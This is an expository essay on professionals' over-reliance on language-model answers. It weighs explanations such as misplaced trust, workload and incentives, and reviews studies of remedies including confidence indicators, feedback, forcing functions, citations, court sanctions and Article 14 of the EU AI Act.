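If hype works through anthropomorphism, the advertisement and the human-like manner both give people the impression that the tool understands the law. Either is enough to create that impression, so the advertisement should make no difference to people using the human-like version. This prediction assumes that the impression is all or nothing. If it can grow stronger, the advertisement would still have some effect on these people, and the results would look more as if the two effects simply added together. Researchers would therefore also need to ask participants how well they thought the tool understood the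 law, and see whether the drop in checking its answers occurred mainly among those whose ratings had risen. This test would still be imperfect, because researchers can't assign the ratings at random.

If the causes strengthen each other, each has a small effect alone (5, 2 and 10 points). Simply adding these effects would give a rate of 37%, but the three causes together produce a rate of 75%. Researchers who varied one cause at a time would find three modest effects and miss most of the problem. The weak results for voices, pronouns and product descriptions are therefore equally compatible with a large joint effect and with none.

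Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 9,000 people that offers slight evidence that the causes strengthen one another. People who started with little trust in AI were reluctant to rely on it however reliable it was, while information about reliability mattered a great deal to people who already had some trust. By analogy, an advertisement might have little effect on a sceptic but a large effect on somebody who already trusts AI a little because a chatbot seemed friendly.

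A trial like this would need about 700 professionals, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in skipped checks from 30% in one half of the trial to 40% in the other. It would need about 2,800 to have the same chance of detecting an extra 10-point rise that appears only when two causes occur together. Ewals and colleagues used a smaller version of this design, crossing two kinds of introductory tutorial with the presence or absence of explanations, but they had only five radiologists in each group, and neither factor was one of the three causes.

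### Explanations that need no misplaced trust

Professionals may also skip checks for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the tool. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, participants explained why they didn't think critically or what got in the way. The most common reason, mentioned by 83 participants, was trust in the AI or reliance on it, but 58 said they had trouble judging the output, 55 that the task was trivial, 44 that they lacked time and 11 that checking wasn't their job.

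Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation. A sales representative in the survey had little time to think about the results because they had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job. Romeo and Conti suggest that some overreliance is a way to reduce mental effort rather than a sign of misplaced trust.

Incentives could have a similar effect. A pharmacist in the survey double-checked a professional development record because a mistake might lead to suspension. Someone drafting a social media post has less to fear and may skip the check, even if their view of the tool is just as accurate.

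Employers can also increase reliance by requiring staff to use AI, or by setting deadlines that assume it saves time. Staff would then rely on AI even if they distrusted it. Hype might still be the original cause if a manager believed the advertising, but then the person with misplaced trust is the manager, who never reads the output. This explanation is conjecture too, since none of the studies here compared workplaces with and without such a requirement.

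Responsibility for checking may be unclear, as it was among the lawyers who signed their colleagues' briefs. A marketing writer in the survey left verification to another part of the team, which is sensible if that part of the team does it. Romeo and Conti report an experiment on choosing job candidates in which emphasising people's responsibility didn't significantly change how thoroughly they checked an AI's recommendations. That is some evidence against unclear responsibility as an explanation, but telling people that they are responsible is different from making them the last person to see the document.

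People may also accept an answer because they like it. In three of the 35 studies in the review, people mainly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought. A lawyer who badly needs a case to support his side has a motive not to examine the one he gets too closely. Romeo and Conti object that this can't explain why some experts follow wrong advice even when they are reluctant to trust it. It also can't explain why people abandon a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion.

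Finally, some professionals are just negligent. They know that the tool invents things and have the time and the duty to check its output, but don't.

### How to tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | She underestimates the error rate, and checks more after learning the true one |
| Workload | Her estimate is accurate, and she checks more in quiet weeks |
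| Weak incentives | She checks more when a mistake would cost her personally |
| Employer's mandate | She relies on the tool less once its use is optional, though her opinion of it hasn't changed |
| Unclear responsibility | She checks more when she knows that nobody else will |
| Negligence | She skips checks even with enough time, sole responsibility and an accurate estimate |

Researchers could test whether misplaced trust is the main reason professionals skip checks. Before a task, they could ask professionals how many of the tool's next 20 answers will be wrong, and then record which sources they open. If those who skip checks give accurate estimates, misplaced trust can't be the main reason. This result is quite possible, because Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy.

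A single observation can't show which explanation is right, because several can be true of the same person. A solicitor who thinks the tool is nearly perfect might still check its output more in quiet weeks because she has nothing else to do. Researchers would have to change her workload and her information about the tool separately and see which affected her checking more.

Checking the work that professionals did before they had chatbots could help to identify negligence. If lawyers who now file false quotations were already misquoting real cases in 2021, AI is probably not the main reason for their carelessness. This check wouldn't work for invented cases, because in 2021 a lawyer normally had to find a case to cite it.

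## What makes professionals check, and does it work?

The same remedy is unlikely to work for every lawyer who files a brief without checking a chatbot's citations. Some think a chatbot can't invent a case and need to learn that it can. Others already know this and need a stronger reason to spend an hour looking up the cases in a database.

A remedy that makes people more careful can also do harm, if it leads them to reject good advice. Suppose a warning leads a doctor to reject 50% of a model's wrong answers instead of 20%, and 15% of its right answers instead of 10%. In an experiment where half of 100 answers are wrong, she rejects 15 more wrong answers and two or three more right ones. In a clinic where only 5 of 100 are wrong, she rejects one or two more wrong answers and about five more right ones. The warning may still be worthwhile, because she might reach the right answer without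 the model, whereas accepting a wrong one could hurt a patient. But experimenters usually plant a lot of errors, so their results can make a remedy look better than it would be in daily use.

### A traffic light beside each answer

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, training alone didn't protect physicians from planted errors. Qazi and colleagues then tried adding a nudge, a change to what people see that leaves all their options open. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of the six containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues.

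The first cue was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which addresses inflated expectations, whether from marketing or from a run of good answers. The second was a score and a coloured light for each recommendation, which addresses automation bias by drawing attention to doubtful cases. In Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give the recommendation a confidence rating. The light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

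Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract doesn't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so it's unclear how much good advice the cues led physicians to reject. If all six cases count equally towards the score and the cues made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores on the three cases with wrong advice by about 15 points. If the cues instead made physicians doubt good advice, lowering scores on those three cases by 4 points, the gain on the cases with wrong advice was about 19 points.

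The same group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The light may also have been more accurate in the trial than it would be in a clinic, because models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they tend to make themselves. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor who relied on it would still be trusting an automated cue.

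How useful a red light is also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark real errors. That share falls to 31% if 10% of recommendations are wrong, and to less than 8% if 2% are wrong. At the 2% error rate, a doctor would investigate about 13 red lights to find one error, and might start ignoring them.

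Even so, the light could save a lot of time. With the model that is wrong 10% of the time, a doctor who checked only the red recommendations would check 26 cases in 100 and look at eight of the ten wrong ones. Checking this way would help a doctor who can't check everything, but the time saved would be a poor reason for a doctor who now checks everything to stop.

### Payment and immediate feedback

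Professionals who know that a model makes mistakes may still skip checking its answers because they have little to gain. Shaw and Nave tested a remedy in their third experiment, which used the same kind of reasoning puzzles as the first two. They recruited 450 people online and paid 238 of them 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery. They also told these people after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 got neither bonuses nor feedback.

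| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved puzzles when it was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

People rejected more than twice as much wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. A general warning that lowers trust in every answer would be expected to make them reject more of both. They still followed 58% of the wrong advice, even with money at stake and the last result on the screen.

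Much of the improvement seems to come from people working harder on the puzzles. The bonus and feedback also raised scores by 22 points on the puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot. Compared with that puzzle, a wrong chatbot reduced the share of correct answers by about the same fraction in both groups, 28% without bonuses and 29% with them. The comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle alone.

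Shaw and Nave didn't test payment and feedback separately. Haduong and Smith's experiment with fake hotel reviews suggests that money alone may do little when people have no good way to check. By showing people how often the chatbot is wrong, feedback could correct misplaced trust as well as encourage effort.

Professionals seldom get feedback like this. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went to another hospital, and a lawyer usually learns that a cited case is invented only if somebody else looks it up. When feedback comes, it may arrive months later and concern one answer out of hundreds.

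An employer could audit a random sample of the answers that staff accepted without checking. This would correct the mistake of counting every unchecked answer as a good one. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, a sample of 20 answers has an 88% chance of containing at least one error. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is only 18%, so the audit would work best for the least reliable tools. Checking 20 answers at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours. None of the experiments described here tested such audits.

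Checking only when unsure would take less work, but it will miss many of the errors that a chatbot has made people confident about. In the third experiment, people's confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and those where it was set to be wrong. Confidence was still of some use, since each extra 10 points went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

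### Making people think first

Designers can also add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users think before they can go on to the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021, including one that asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that forcing functions in that study reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

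Answering before seeing the advice addresses automation bias by giving people their own judgement to compare with it. This reduced overreliance in Swaroop's experiment with the sick aliens, particularly under time pressure. It suits a doctor choosing between diagnoses or a pathologist estimating a percentage. It is less useful to a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a case she doesn't know, because she has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's, although she can decide in advance what point the case must support.

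Professionals also ask models for long documents, which have no single answer to commit to. In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people used an AI tool that planned a writing task, such as analysing a set of product reviews, and then produced a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

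Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining it with the what-if question may have been no help, or even worse than doing one exercise alone. Yet people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a firm that surveyed its staff to choose between the two would probably pick the less effective one.

Looking for assumptions should help a consultant notice that a plan treats online reviewers as typical customers. It won't reveal that the draft contains an invented sales figure, because the plan can be sensible even when the figure is false. She still has to look up the figure to catch that error.

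### Ten answers instead of one

A chatbot normally gives one reply at a time, as a person would, although it could have answered the same question in many different ways. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested whether showing people several replies at once would make them see the model as less human and trust it more appropriately. Each of 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one question and saw a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with the similarities highlighted.

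The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, anthropomorphism or workload, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed one. In interviews, people also seemed to react in opposite ways, which would tend to cancel out in an average. One participant saw a range of answers and concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Two participants thought the variation made the model seem more human, since people also phrase things differently each time.

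Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are right. One of the questions was a puzzle about three girls, including Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest child in her family. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira as the girl with an elder brother, although some of them later contradicted this. A reader who went with the majority would have been wrong. Comparing the answers doesn't verify them, because they all come from the same model.

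Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. A solicitor who sees three different notice periods in ten answers knows she needs to open the statute. But she has to read more to find this out. Swoopes and colleagues allowed up to two minutes for a single answer and up to four minutes for ten answers, and looking up the statute might take no longer.

### Links to sources

Links make checking easier because the user doesn't have to find the source. They help only if people open them and can tell whether the source supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the second condition. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer.

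Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

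Their view of the citations was strongly associated with what they did when CORA disagreed with them.

| Physician's view of the passages | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer nearly always resisted it, which is how checking should work. Those who thought they saw support gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had committed to it beforehand and had just read the source. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. These physicians did check, and requiring them to read more passages of the same kind might not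 have helped.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive. A physician who is unsure of her first answer may be more likely both to think a citation supports CORA's answer and to switch to that answer, even if the citation itself has little influence on her. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only concern the same subject.

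The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Across all the decisions in the table, they turned down a correct answer from CORA 61 times and gave up a correct one of their own 17 times. Even when they saw no supporting citation, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases. By being sceptical in those cases, they kept 23 correct answers but missed 33 corrections. On exam questions like these, with an assistant this accurate, always following CORA would have given better results than judging its citations. Doing so with real patients would be risky, particularly since Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which the search had found enough evidence.

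The study can't show whether people open links, because the passages were already on the screen with relevant sentences highlighted, and physicians had to judge each one before continuing. In a normal product, a busy user can see that an answer has four citations and move on without opening them. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay people said they trusted a model's answers more when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones. Links may therefore increase trust among people who never click on them.

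Some professionals in the survey by Lee and colleagues said they consulted outside sources, but they chose which examples to describe. None of the studies described here logged how often professionals open a tool's links when they aren't required to. Vendors could presumably find this out from their own records.

### Sanctions and professional guidance

Courts can make carelessness expensive. Suppose it would take a lawyer two hours, worth $600, to look up every citation in a brief. The brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and the court has a 50% chance of noticing. With a fine of $3,000, the median in Vaquill's analysis, skipping the check costs her an average of

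0.1 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $150

The fine alone would justify two hours of checking only if it were at least $12,000. Most lawyers have better reasons to check, such as protecting their clients and reputations and avoiding a published opinion about their conduct. But a lawyer who considers only the fine may find the risk tolerable.

A fine can't deter a lawyer who is sure that her research tool never invents cases. She sees no chance of being sanctioned for one, so making the fine ten times larger wouldn't change her behavior. Sanctions are therefore better suited to correcting weak incentives and negligence than misplaced trust. They could still reduce misplaced trust indirectly, because lawyers who read about them learn what a chatbot can invent.

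Discouragingly, Feldman and one of the lawyers in Mississippi kept citing nonexistent cases after learning of the problem. However, lawyers who started checking after reading about such incidents don't appear in any database, so databases can't show how many there are.

The rising number of cases doesn't settle the question either. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers was about three-quarters higher for 2026 up to October than for all of 2025, even though courts imposed well-publicised penalties. If lawyers filed twice as many AI-assisted documents in those months of 2026 as in all of 2025, the share with a detected false citation fell.

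A better test would compare courts that introduced rules on AI-generated citations at different times. Researchers could randomly sample filings from before and after each rule and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Liu and colleagues' check of ChatGPT's citations suggests this is feasible.

Professional guidance mostly restates existing duties. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI says that lawyers must review the output of these tools, and that the amount of review depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, since a reworded email needs less checking than a list of precedents. But lawyers must then judge how much to check, and misplaced trust distorts that judgement. A lawyer who wrongly believes her tool is nearly perfect can follow the guidance in good faith and check very little.

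### Review policies and responsibility

Firms can require checks, but a policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will do them. Goldberg Segalla's policy didn't prevent the false citations in the Chicago case, but it was only five days old, so the case isn't strong evidence against such policies.

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 50%, 25% get through, more than the 20% that one careful person would have missed. A firm can reduce this risk by giving the two people different jobs. For example, one could confirm that every case exists while the other reads the most important cases. The firm could also ask for a copy of each cited decision, because it is easier to tick a box without thinking than to produce a copy.

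There is little evidence on the effect of responsibility itself. Stressing it made no significant difference to checking in the job-candidate experiment that Romeo and Conti describe. A registered trial for doctors, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence*, tests this more directly with four groups. The researchers tell one group that they alone are responsible for the diagnosis, and another that they share the responsibility equally with the AI. A third sees reminders of responsibility at key points where their judgement differs from the AI's, and a fourth gets no message.

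The reminders should at least reach doctors when they might abandon a correct judgement. They could also make doctors keep a wrong one, so the trial will need to count both. And they can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to trigger them.

Sanctions, guidance and review policies may well make professionals check language models more, but none of these studies shows that they do. The evidence consists of individual failures and of counts that could rise for several reasons.

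### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override that output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

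Most of the professionals described so far would fall outside Article 14. "High-risk" covers a list of uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges research the law, as well as AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a language model could be covered, and so might a doctor whose diagnostic software counts as a regulated product. A lawyer who drafts a brief or a consultant who writes a report with a general chatbot normally wouldn't be.

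The duties in Article 14 don't apply yet, so it is too early to measure whether they change what anyone does. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It also requires a provider only to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, not to ensure that they verify answers. The provider might try to raise awareness with an on-screen notice or a training course, but a user who has read the notice can still accept a wrong answer without opening a source.
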